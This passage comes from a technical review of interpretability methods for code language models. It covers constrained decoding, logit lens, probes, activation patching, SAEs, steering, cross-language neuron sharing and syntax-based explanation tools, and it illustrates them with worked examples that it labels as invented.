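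The number of samples needed depends on the grammar. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B with ASAp and with plain masking. They measured how close each method came to the target distribution by comparing an average over its outputs with the value expected under that distribution. The summed squared error was lower with ASAp than with masking on 15 string-manipulation problems (1.24 against 2.26) and 15 bit-vector problems (0.80 against 1.85), but slightly higher on six sentence-parsing problems. On one problem where ASAp converged quickly, it produced 1,588 correct solutions, against 12 for masking. On another where it converged slowly, it produced 69, against 363 for masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can converge slowly because it has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially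 with length.

Several 2026 methods try to estimate how an output will continue with less computation. Dang and colleagues first tighten the mask so that it excludes any token from which the output could not be completed within the length limit. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a limit of 128 tokens and four candidate outputs in parallel, this raised the share of valid JSON function calls from about 95% to 100%. A stricter mask alone would not help with the five-bit strings, because `00000` fits within the limit. The researchers therefore also train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model's outputs. With this model, they can calculate the probability of a valid completion exactly.

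They combine these estimates with *sequential Monte Carlo*, a method that extends several candidates at once and keeps or drops them according to weights. When plain masking supplies the candidates, the weight at each step is the admissible probability. On a text-to-SQL benchmark with four candidates, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 65.4% with plain masking to 67.9% with the hidden Markov model. With only one candidate, and so no selection, the share fell from 59.8% to 56.2%. The hidden Markov model made generation three to ten times slower than unconstrained decoding, depending on its size.

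Özgü and colleagues estimate c with a small classifier that uses information the masking software already has. For each grammar, they take 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record the parser state, the lexer state and the next token at every position. The classifier learns to predict from these whether the finished output will be valid. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a logistic regression brought the output distribution closer to the target than plain masking did on 12 of 14 bit-vector grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar because it takes so much computation. On SQL, they tested only four queries and the results were mixed, with masking still the best method on the one query that joined two tables.

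GrammarRL changes the model instead of the sampling. Tuccio and colleagues reward a model for constrained outputs that are probable under its original, unmasked distribution and from which the original model can reconstruct the input. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary constrained decoding across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, though none of the tasks involved code. The method may suit an application, but an interpretability study of the trained model would examine a different network from the original.

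Even perfect grammar-aligned decoding hides the model's errors. It preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to valid strings and discards all information about invalid ones. In the five-bit example, the uniform model produces a valid string 17/32 of the time, or about 53%. A second model that produced only valid strings, each with probability 1/17, would have the same output distribution after alignment.

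### When the constraint does not match the language

So far the grammar has matched the target language, but in practice a constraint may forbid valid programs or allow invalid ones. Biagiola and colleagues distinguish three sets of programs: those the model is reasonably likely to write, those in the target language, and those the constraint permits. A constraint is *sound* if it permits only programs in the target language, and *complete* if it permits every program in that language.

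One test used a constraint that enforces both syntax and types in TypeScript. The constraint covers most of the language but excludes features such as *forward references*, in which a program uses a function before defining it. Six models wrote solutions to 159 short problems, ten times each at three temperature settings, and two of the models also worked on a larger set of 390. The models solved more problems without the constraint in every configuration, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, dropped from 82.3% to 72.3% with the constraint. Much of the loss came from outputs that ran out of time or tokens.

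The researchers trace the problem to gaps in the constraint. Without constraints, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the constraint would have rejected 982 of them. In one solution, the unconstrained model calls `isPalindrome` and defines it further down. Under the constraint, the software blocks the call after `is`, and the model completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for an invalid number. The program still compiles but no longer solves the problem.

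At a low temperature, the model's unmasked probabilities were significantly lower for constrained solutions than for unconstrained ones on about 22% of problems, averaged over models and datasets. The difference disappeared on problems that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without the constraint.

Biagiola and colleagues varied the grammar's completeness directly, using TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and measured how often the output exactly matched a reference document. A complete grammar raised the rate for Gemma-2-2B from 31.3% to 48.1%. It made almost no difference to Qwen-2.5-32B, which went from 40.3% to 41.3%, and none to the newer Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, which stayed at 62.5%. When the grammar was altered to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B fell to 1.9%, and nearly all of its outputs hit the time or token limit. Forbidding comments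 caused no such drop.

That collapse also affects how to interpret the admissible probability. Without constraints, Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B made syntax errors in only 0.2% of the TOML documents it finished, so it had evidently learned the format. But the altered grammar would count an ordinary space as inadmissible, which would lower the measure. Researchers therefore need to check the grammar against the real language before they attribute a low value to the model. A grammar that allows too much would make the measure too high. TOML forbids defining the same key twice, but even the complete grammar could not enforce this. Of the 102 errors that Qwen-2.5-32B made in 1,000 documents written without constraints, 66 were such conflicts.

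### What a study should record

A study that uses constrained decoding should record the logits before masking, the mask, and how often the mask changed the choice of token. The logits and the mask together give the total probability of the admissible tokens at each step. When the software always picks the most probable token, the mask has changed the choice whenever the most probable token before masking was inadmissible. When it samples at random, researchers can draw from the unmasked distribution until they get an admissible token. This produces the same distribution as masking and renormalising, and they can count each rejected draw as an error.

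A mask does not change some measurements, such as the logit difference between 15 and 13 when both are admissible, because renormalisation divides all admissible probabilities by the same total. It may still change the probability of 15 a great deal.

A changed token also affects everything that follows, because the model continues from text it might never have written. Researchers should therefore analyse activations after the first change separately, or compare them with activations from an unconstrained run that is checked only at the end. In the palindrome example, the record would show that the mask blocked `isPalindrome` right after `is`. Without that record, a researcher could spend a long time searching the activations for the model's reason to test for invalid numbers.

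## Which interpretability tools carry over to code, and what must change in them?

The logit lens, probes, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering all work on vectors of activations, so researchers can apply them to a model that writes Python without changing the mathematics. But they have to choose inputs differently, run extra controls and score results in new ways. A parser or interpreter can do some of this work.

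### The logit lens

For layer k, the logit lens computes

```
lens(k) = softmax( LayerNorm(xₖ) · W_U )
```

where xₖ is the residual stream, W_U is the matrix that normally converts the final vector to logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that comes before it. The result is a distribution over single tokens, which causes trouble when the thing of interest takes several. If `rectangle_area` and `rectangle_width` both begin with the token `rectangle`, the lens can show that the model is about to write that token, but not which name it will finish. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, mostly use continuations that one token can identify, and accept longer ones only if the first token settles the meaning.

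Whitespace also makes the lens harder to read. In Python, indentation determines which block a line belongs to, and a model's vocabulary may have separate tokens for four spaces, eight spaces, or a line break followed by spaces. At the end of a line, the lens may show only these tokens, which look alike on screen even though one continues a loop and another ends it. To find out what the next line will say, researchers should read the lens at the whitespace token, where the model predicts the line's first word.

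Brackets can share a token too, as when CodeLlama-7b ends `print(str(1))` with the single token `))`. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) therefore measured the model's preference for `))` over `)`. Each prompt also began with a comment stating the intended value, since `print(str(1` could otherwise continue with another digit. When the line needed two brackets, `))` typically entered the lens's top ten at layer 18 of the model's 32 and reached first place at layer 25.

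Readings from early layers are less trustworthy because training never required the final matrix to decode their vectors. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore uses only the last ten layers. It treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output. The tuned lens, a variant, trains a separate correction for each layer. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, decided against it because it learns to reproduce the model's final prediction and so may erase the intermediate tokens they were looking for.

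With code, one could also add up the lens probabilities of all syntactically valid tokens at each layer. This sum would show roughly at which layer the prediction becomes valid syntax, even at positions where more than one token could be right.

### Probes and control tasks

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, parsed solutions to programming problems and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the type of syntax-tree node each token belongs to, such as a function definition or a loop. A study like this needs a rule for model tokens that span two grammatical units, like the `):` in the first section.

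A single accuracy figure is too crude for a probe that predicts a whole tree. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López and colleagues compare the predicted tree's constituents, the groups of tokens under each node, with those of the true tree, which they get from the parser tree-sitter. If the probe predicts three constituents, two of them correct, and the true tree has four, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and the F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.57.

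A parser computes its labels from the tokens alone, and a model's activations contain a great deal of information about the tokens. A powerful probe trained on enough of these labels could therefore learn to parse, so its success would be weak evidence that the model itself parses.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. A *control task* gives every distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can only memorise them. In `area`, for example, a parser would label the first `h` as a parameter and the second as an operand of `+`, whereas a control task would give both the same arbitrary label. The measure of interest is

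```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early English language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have looked equivalent if compared only by accuracy on the real task. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

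Code needs further controls because a token's identity often reveals its label. In Python, the keyword `return` always starts a return statement, so a probe could label it correctly without any information about context. A probe on the model's initial vectors, before any attention, shows how well labels can be predicted from identity alone. *AST-Probe* includes this baseline for CodeBERT.

A probe can also predict a token's label from its position, since parameters come near the start of a function and return statements near the end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem outside code. Its probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed, and states from early in a chain of thought succeed more often. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes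 at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. Their AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could use the same shuffle to test probes for syntax.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that random labels cannot be in the representation. A control label depends only on which word is present, and the activations usually encode that, so a high control score may reflect how easy the word is to read off rather than the probe's own capacity. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore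 best reported alongside other baselines. For program execution, researchers have a stronger control, described in a later section, in which they change what the instructions of a small language mean.

### Activation patching with paired programs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching as a three-run procedure. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and store its activations, then run it on a corrupted prompt, and finally repeat the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run.

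The two prompts should have equal numbers of tokens, so that each position plays the same role in both. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes deletions and insertions from its patching experiments because they change the length, and drops any other pair whose lengths differ. For code, length should be counted in the model's own tokens, so replacing `w` with `width` keeps the length only if `width` is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

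Both programs should normally also be valid. Renaming `h` to `k` only in the parameter list of `area` leaves the later `h` undefined, so the two programs differ in correctness as well as in a name. A script can generate thousands of candidate pairs, discard those of unequal length, parse the rest and run them to find the right answer for each.

Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, which avoids the need for a second prompt. But Zhang and Nanda found that using noise instead of replacing tokens can change a study's conclusions. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it would never normally reach, and they recommend replacement. Replacement is also preferable for code because a noisy vector doesn't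 correspond to any program, so there is nothing to run in an interpreter to find the right output.

A task from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, provides a good pair. Their models, which they trained on Python with most weights held at zero, had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`, and the rest of the prompt is the same. Here is a pair of this kind:

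```
clean:      print("area     correct next token:  "
corrupted:  print('area     correct next token:  '
```

Let the logit difference be the logit of the double quote minus that of the single quote. The logits below are invented.

| Run | Double quote | Single quote | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| corrupted | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| patched | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

In the corrupted run, the model makes the single quote about 20 times as probable as the double quote. After the patch, it makes the double quote about 9.5 times as probable as the single. The share of the original difference that the patch restores is

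```
share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
               = (2.25 + 3) / (4 + 3)
               = 0.75
```

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can fall outside this range, and a negative value means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

How to interpret the 0.75 depends on where the patch was made. Before the first layer, patching the residual stream at the opening quote would restore everything, because it amounts to replacing the token, while patching at `area` would restore nothing, because both programs have the same token there. By later layers, attention may have copied the type of quote to the position of `area`, in which case a patch there would restore more. Researchers can find where the information moves by repeating the patch at every layer. The section on brackets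 and strings describes the full circuit for this task, which Gao and colleagues traced.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right token, partly because probability can miss components that hurt performance. In the corrupted run above, the double quote has a probability of about 5% if the two quotes share nearly all the probability. A harmful component could lower this by at most five percentage points, but it could lower the logit difference much further.

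### Checking SAE features against a parser

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by showing a language model examples of text that activate it and asking what they have in common. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists a few labels for Gemma-2-2b features, including "occurrences of the 'namespace' keyword in code" and "references to specific tech products and their features". A parser can check the first label on code that wasn't used to write it, but checking the second still requires human judgement.

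The check should not use plain accuracy. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) points out, most features are inactive on most tokens, so a label can look accurate simply because nothing happens. Suppose that 100,000 tokens of unseen code contain 200 `namespace` keywords, and that the feature is active on 250 tokens, of which 150 are those keywords:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.85% |
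| Accuracy of a feature that is never active | 99.80% |
| Precision (150 of 250) | 60% |
| Recall (150 of 200) | 75% |
| F1 | 0.67 |

The 100 false alarms would be worth reading. If most of them are the word "namespace" in comments or variable names, the feature responds to the word, and it is wrong to label it a keyword feature. A parser can separate these cases, and a researcher can check the result by writing new files with the word in each role.

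This works best if the label is a condition that is true or false at every token. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses such conditions to label single weights in the quote-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues, for example "Inside double-quoted span". Each label gets the lower of its scores on a recovery test and an inverse test, so a high score on one cannot offset a low score on the other. A parser could compute many such conditions directly.

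### Scoring steered code

Steering studies on code can use software to check whether the output has changed as intended, whereas studies on prose often need a judge to decide, for example, whether it has become more polite. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) takes programs where a model correctly predicts a type annotation and edits them, for example by renaming types or removing other annotations, until the prediction is wrong. The steering vector at each layer is the mean difference between the activations for the original and edited programs. The expected type is known from the start, so the study needs no judge to decide whether steering has corrected the prediction.

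Longer outputs need several scores. Suppose a steering vector is meant to make a model use recursion instead of loops. A parser can count the functions that call themselves, but a model could produce many such functions that never finish. A study should therefore also report how many outputs parse and how many pass their tests, with the same figures for the unsteered model and for a random vector of equal length. The random vector matters more for code than for prose, because a disturbance that makes a paragraph slightly clumsy may break every program. Constrained decoding should be off, since its mask would prevent syntax errors that the steering would otherwise cause. A later section covers the results of steering and SAEs on faulty code.

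### Do models use the same parts for code and prose?

Researchers have already labelled many features in prose. If a model processes code with the same components, some of those labels could save work.

Kargaran and colleagues looked for shared components in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 581 code snippets, each written in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, and had the models translate between every pair of languages. They replaced each predicted token with the expected one so that an early mistake would not affect later predictions. They applied the logit lens at each layer and checked the top ten tokens against an English dictionary and the keywords of 22 programming languages, keeping only words that form a single token.

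In the first half of the layers, almost nothing recognisable had a noticeable probability. From about layer 15, the probabilities of English words and programming keywords rose together. They at first exceeded the probability of the expected token, which became the most likely in the final layers. English accounted for the most probability. Among programming languages, the output language had the highest probability, followed by others such as C++ and C#, while the input language had less influence. For example, when CodeLlama 7B translated a loop from Java to Rust, its middle layers gave "range", "until" and "interval", none of which is a keyword in either language.

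These results suggest that the models represent an idea such as "a range of numbers" before they choose Rust's notation for it. The proportions are harder to interpret because an English dictionary has far more entries than a list of keywords, and many keywords, such as `for` and `return`, are also English words. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists. Wu and colleagues had earlier reported a similar pattern for arithmetic in Llama-3. When the model had to complete a sum, the numeral and the matching English word had similar lens probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated.

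Kargaran and colleagues also searched for neurons specific to one language, using English and 11 programming languages. Their method, LAPE, measures how often each MLP neuron is active in each language and computes the entropy of those frequencies. A neuron equally active in all 12 languages has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5, and one active in a single language has an entropy of 0. They set the lowest-entropy neurons for each language to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in that language and in the others.

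In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's neurons mostly hurt the model's performance on that language, although the separation was weak for Java and C#. In CodeLlama 7B, English was the only language for which removing its neurons hurt performance clearly more than it did on the other languages. The researchers suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because the model was trained heavily on code, but they have not tested this on other models. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the top layers, which produce the output tokens.

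Yin and colleagues found that LAPE, a method designed for natural languages, fails a stricter test, in which they removed the neurons it selects from Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often at least one of three attempts at a programming problem passed all of the problem's tests. Removing the "Python" neurons lowered this rate from 46.3% to 42.8% for Python and from 40.9% to 26.0% for JavaScript. Removing the "Java" neurons slightly raised the rate for Java. They argue that constructs shared between languages, such as `for` and `while`, distort the entropy score LAPE uses to select neurons.

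Their alternative multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient with respect to that activation, so a neuron scores highly only if changing its activation would affect the prediction. The table shows the pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B after removing the neurons this score selects.

| Neurons removed | C++ | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.6% | 46.3% | 34.8% | 40.9% |
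| 2,290 "C++" | 6.7% | 48.2% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| 4,656 "Python" | 29.3% | 7.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% |
| 315 "Go" | 38.4% | 44.5% | 4.3% | 43.9% |

The Go neurons come closest to being specific to one language. The Python neurons are nearly as important for JavaScript as for Python in this model, but not in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where removing them lowered JavaScript only from 98.2% to 97.0%. In that larger model, removing the same number of random neurons lowered Python from 76.8% to 54.9%. Removing the Python neurons lowered it further, to 43.9%, but part of that further drop may be general damage. Yin and colleagues also found a set of under 1% of neurons whose removal reduced scores in every programming language to zero in both models. They did not measure the effect on English, so these neurons may be specific to code or may support language in general.

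These two studies suggest starting with the middle layers when reusing features from prose, and being more cautious near the output, where the model's computation becomes specific to one notation. They also show that a result on sharing in one model may not hold in another of similar size and family.

### Arithmetic in symbols, words and Python

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. These models represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, so each answer is a single prediction. The format made a large difference to accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

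Earlier work found that such models calculate with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Naganna and colleagues looked for these neurons separately in each format. They used a fast gradient-based approximation to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each one to measure its effect exactly. In Llama-3-8B, the lists for the three formats overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

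Replacing the shared neurons' activations with average values quickly destroyed performance, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the models' performance on addition and subtraction. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

The researchers then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come mostly from the state of a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format.

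The patching result supports a weaker conclusion, because the copied activations may already have contained the finished answer. The patches covered layers from 16 upwards, and a linear probe could read the answer from the residual stream at layer 19 with more than 50% accuracy in all three formats. If the answer was already there, the experiment shows that the later layers can output an answer in any format when these neurons supply it, but not that the failed run was attempting the same calculation.

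The neurons' roles were also less stable than their locations. When the researchers classified the patterns each shared neuron responds to, only 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats. The share ranged from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Many of the other neurons matched in part, since a neuron can respond to several patterns, and agreement was well above chance.

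A label from word problems is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a neuron does in Python, but it needs retesting on code. The study also covers only how the model calculates a number. Llama-3-8B might use these neurons to complete `assert area(3, 4) ==`, but it can write `return w * (h + 1)` without doing any arithmetic.

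## How can token scores be turned into explanations about program structure?

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes. The sixteen tokens of `area` get sixteen numbers, and a fifty-line function may get several hundred. Developers can do little with such a list because they think about conditions, loops and parameter lists, while the numbers belong to pieces such as `(`, `+` or the first half of a variable name.

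Researchers have therefore tried to combine token scores into scores for larger parts of a program or prompt. Much of this work comes from one group at William & Mary.

### Grouping scores by syntax-tree node

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, introduced a method called ASTxplainer. It has four steps:

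1. The model reads a program and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it.
2. The parser tree-sitter builds a syntax tree that keeps every token as a leaf, including the brackets.
3. The software matches the model's tokens to the leaves by their position in the text. If the model splits `string` into `str` and `ing`, both pieces belong to one leaf.
4. For each node, the software combines the probabilities of all the tokens below it, using a mean, median or maximum.

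*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) presents ASTrust, a later version that works in much the same way. Both methods also sort the nodes into ten categories, such as decisions, iterations and operators. The paper assumes that a model token never covers more than one leaf, which is false for tokens such as the `):` in the first section.

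Here is the procedure applied to `return w * (h + 1)`, with invented probabilities and a model whose tokens match Python's:

| `return` | `w` | `*` | `(` | `h` | `+` | `1` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The model did not expect the opening bracket. It probably expected `h`, which would have given the ordinary area of a rectangle. How visible this is higher up the tree depends on how one combines the numbers:

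| Node | Mean | Median | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `h + 1` | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| `(h + 1)` | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| `w * (h + 1)` | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| whole statement | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.017 |

The median suggests high confidence in the whole statement, although the model gave a probability of only 4% to the token that changes what the function computes. The product, 1.7% for this statement, is the probability of the model generating exactly these tokens at this point. But the product shrinks as a node gets longer, so it is a poor way to compare nodes of different lengths.

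The ASTxplainer paper contains an example of the problem. Its diagram gives a parameter list a score of 0.23, which is the mean of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The study uses medians, which would give a score of 0.1.

### Confidence is not a cause

Palacio and colleagues applied ASTxplainer to 12 open models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They used about 50,000 Python snippets that developers had committed to GitHub in 2022, after the collection of the models' training data. The scores therefore show how well each model predicted code that people had written. Three versions of CodeGen-2B, which differ in their training, give the clearest comparison:

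| Training data | All nodes | Iterations | Data types | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly English | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| plus several programming languages | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| plus more Python | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Training on code barely changed the score for iterations. The researchers suggest this is because `for` and `while` are also common English words with similar meanings.

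The "natural language" category includes variable names, and its low scores don't show that the models had trouble with syntax. If `w` and `width` are equally good names, even an excellent model may give each of them a probability below 50%. The admissible probability described earlier avoids this problem, since it would count both names.

A node score is useful as a warning only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Palacio and colleagues state this condition in the ASTrust paper and cite earlier work that found code-completion models to be well calibrated. But knowing how often the model is right doesn't explain why it preferred one token to another. Explaining that requires evidence from interventions or from inside the model, such as the attribution graphs described in a later section.

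The ASTxplainer paper also makes a causal claim. It estimates that confidence in identifiers has an effect of −1.78 on the loss of GPT-Neo-125M and −2.89 on that of the Python version of CodeGen-2B. The *loss* is the standard measure of a model's prediction error:

```
loss = − (sum of log P(token) over all tokens) / (number of tokens)
```

The supposed cause and effect are thus both calculated from the same probabilities. In the invented example, raising the bracket's probability from 0.04 to 0.40 would lower the loss from 0.51 to 0.22 simply because the loss is calculated using that probability. The estimates can show which kinds of node are associated with a high loss, but not what causes the model to predict well or badly.

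### Estimating the effect of a program property

Another method, do_code, asks whether a property of the code or the model affects its predictions. Suppose a model does worse on prompts that contain buggy code. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, point out that the bugs may not be responsible, since buggy programs may also be longer. In this example the bug is the *treatment*, accuracy is the *outcome*, and length is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both. Here are some invented results for 200 programs:

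| | Buggy | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 80% of 20 | 80% of 80 |
| Long programs | 60% of 80 | 60% of 20 |
| All programs | 64% | 76% |

Overall, the model is 12 points less accurate on buggy programs. Among programs of similar length there is no difference. The *average treatment effect* compares treated and untreated cases within each group and weights the groups by their size:

```
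effect = sum over groups of  share of group × (mean outcome if treated − mean outcome if untreated)
       = 0.5 × (80% − 80%) + 0.5 × (60% − 60%) = 0
```

do_code begins with a diagram of which variables are thought to influence which. The researchers then work out what they need to adjust for, estimate the effect, and try to refute the result. A placebo test, for example, replaces the treatment with random values, which should make the effect disappear.

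One study examined ten models, including recurrent networks and transformers, trained on the CodeSearchNet dataset. Buggy code in the prompt had no apparent causal effect on performance, even where the two were highly correlated. The number of layers also correlated strongly with the probability of the right token, but its estimated effect was close to zero. Near-duplicates in the training data, which differed only in details such as names, values and comments, did affect the loss.

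In the BERT-like models, hiding random tokens did more damage than hiding tokens from particular grammatical categories. The researchers take this as a sign that these models do not fully capture the structure of code. However, a random selection may include more informative tokens. Probes have also recovered syntax trees from the hidden states of similar models, as the next section explains.

All such estimates depend on the diagram. If programs with bugs also come from less common libraries, and the diagram omits this, adjusting for length will not remove the bias. Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If a bug makes a program longer and the extra length makes the model's predictions worse, adjusting for length hides part of the bug's effect. The refutation tests can reveal a fragile estimate, but an estimate may pass them even if the diagram is incomplete.

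Palacio and colleagues say they rely on statistical adjustment because researchers can't make developers remove their comments and can't train hundreds of models to test each treatment. That is a good reason to use it for questions about training data or the number of layers. Questions about the prompt can be tested more simply, by inserting a bug into a program and running the model on both versions. If the two versions are closely matched, most confounders stay fixed without anyone having to list them.

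### Finding a small set of sufficient tokens

*On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeQ, which explains a prediction by searching for a *rationale*, a small set of earlier tokens from which the model would still make the same prediction. Trying every set would take too long, so the search adds one token at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the probability of the predicted token.

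A model predicting the closing bracket in `return w * (h + 1)` might give `)` a probability of 25% when its only input is `(`. Adding `1` might raise this to 55% and make `)` the most likely token, so the rationale would be `(` and `1`. A rationale is enough to produce the prediction, but other sets of tokens may be too, and the model may have relied on different tokens when it had the whole line.

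Models do not normally see input with most of the words missing, so the researchers fine-tuned codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model, for 60,000 steps on text with randomly dropped words. Their results describe this fine-tuned model, which may use its input differently from the original.

They then applied CodeQ to four kinds of prompt, with 100 sequences of each kind and 30 samples per sequence, and grouped the rationale tokens by syntactic category. Indentation, punctuation and general expressions appeared often, while conditionals and Boolean values appeared less. In one example, the rationale for `else` included the word "if" from the English part of the prompt, where it was unrelated to a conditional statement.

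The researchers conclude that the model may rely on meaningless tokens. But indentation and punctuation are very common in Python, so they would likely appear in many rationales even if the search picked tokens at random. The counts need to be compared with each category's share of the input. Indentation also has meaning in Python, where it determines which `if` an `else` belongs to.

A conference version, *Enabling Global Human Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2026), reports that grouping tokens into categories reduced the explanations' entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 50%. Merging tokens that occur always reduces entropy, so a lower entropy means a simpler explanation but not necessarily a more accurate one. For example, sixteen equally common tokens have an entropy of 4 bits, and sorting them into any four equal groups reduces it to 2 bits.

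### Scoring larger parts of the prompt

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a method that divides the input into larger pieces from the start, splitting a prompt into phrases or a function into its main statements. It removes different combinations of these pieces, runs the model again, and measures how similar each output is to the original. It doesn't need access to the model's probabilities or activations, so it also works on commercial models.

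A part's score is its *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory. This is the average change from adding the part, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a prompt has one part that asks for the area of a rectangle and another that asks for an extra row of tiles. The results below are invented.

| Parts included | Similarity to original code | Passes `area(3, 4) == 15` |
|---|---|---|
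| neither | 0.1 | 0 |
| rectangle only | 0.8 | 0 |
| tiles only | 0.3 | 0 |
| both | 1.0 | 1 |

Adding the rectangle part raises the similarity by 0.7 whether it comes first or second, and adding the tiles part raises it by 0.2. The scores are 78% and 22% when scaled to add up to 100%. If we use the test result instead of similarity, each part scores 50%, because the function passes only when both are present. FeatureSHAP compares code with CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity in text, syntax and data flow. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not capture whether two programs behave alike.

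A test of FeatureSHAP used GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to generate code from BigCodeBench prompts and summarise functions from CodeSearchNet. The test inserted an irrelevant phrase into each input and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, so the phrase should get a score near zero. For nonsense sentences, FeatureSHAP's average scores ranged from 0.010 to 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scoring.

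A harder test used phrases from other tasks in the same benchmark and added a stronger baseline, GPT-5-mini, which estimated each part's importance directly. FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant phrase a lower average score in five of eight comparisons and a higher one in three.

These tests favour FeatureSHAP, because it scores a phrase by how much the output changes and the researchers had already discarded every case where the output changed. The tests also check only whether irrelevant parts get low scores, so a method that gave all the credit to the wrong requirement would pass. Still, a large change in output after removing part of a prompt is evidence that the output depended on that part, and a confidence score cannot provide such evidence.

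### What developers' opinions can show

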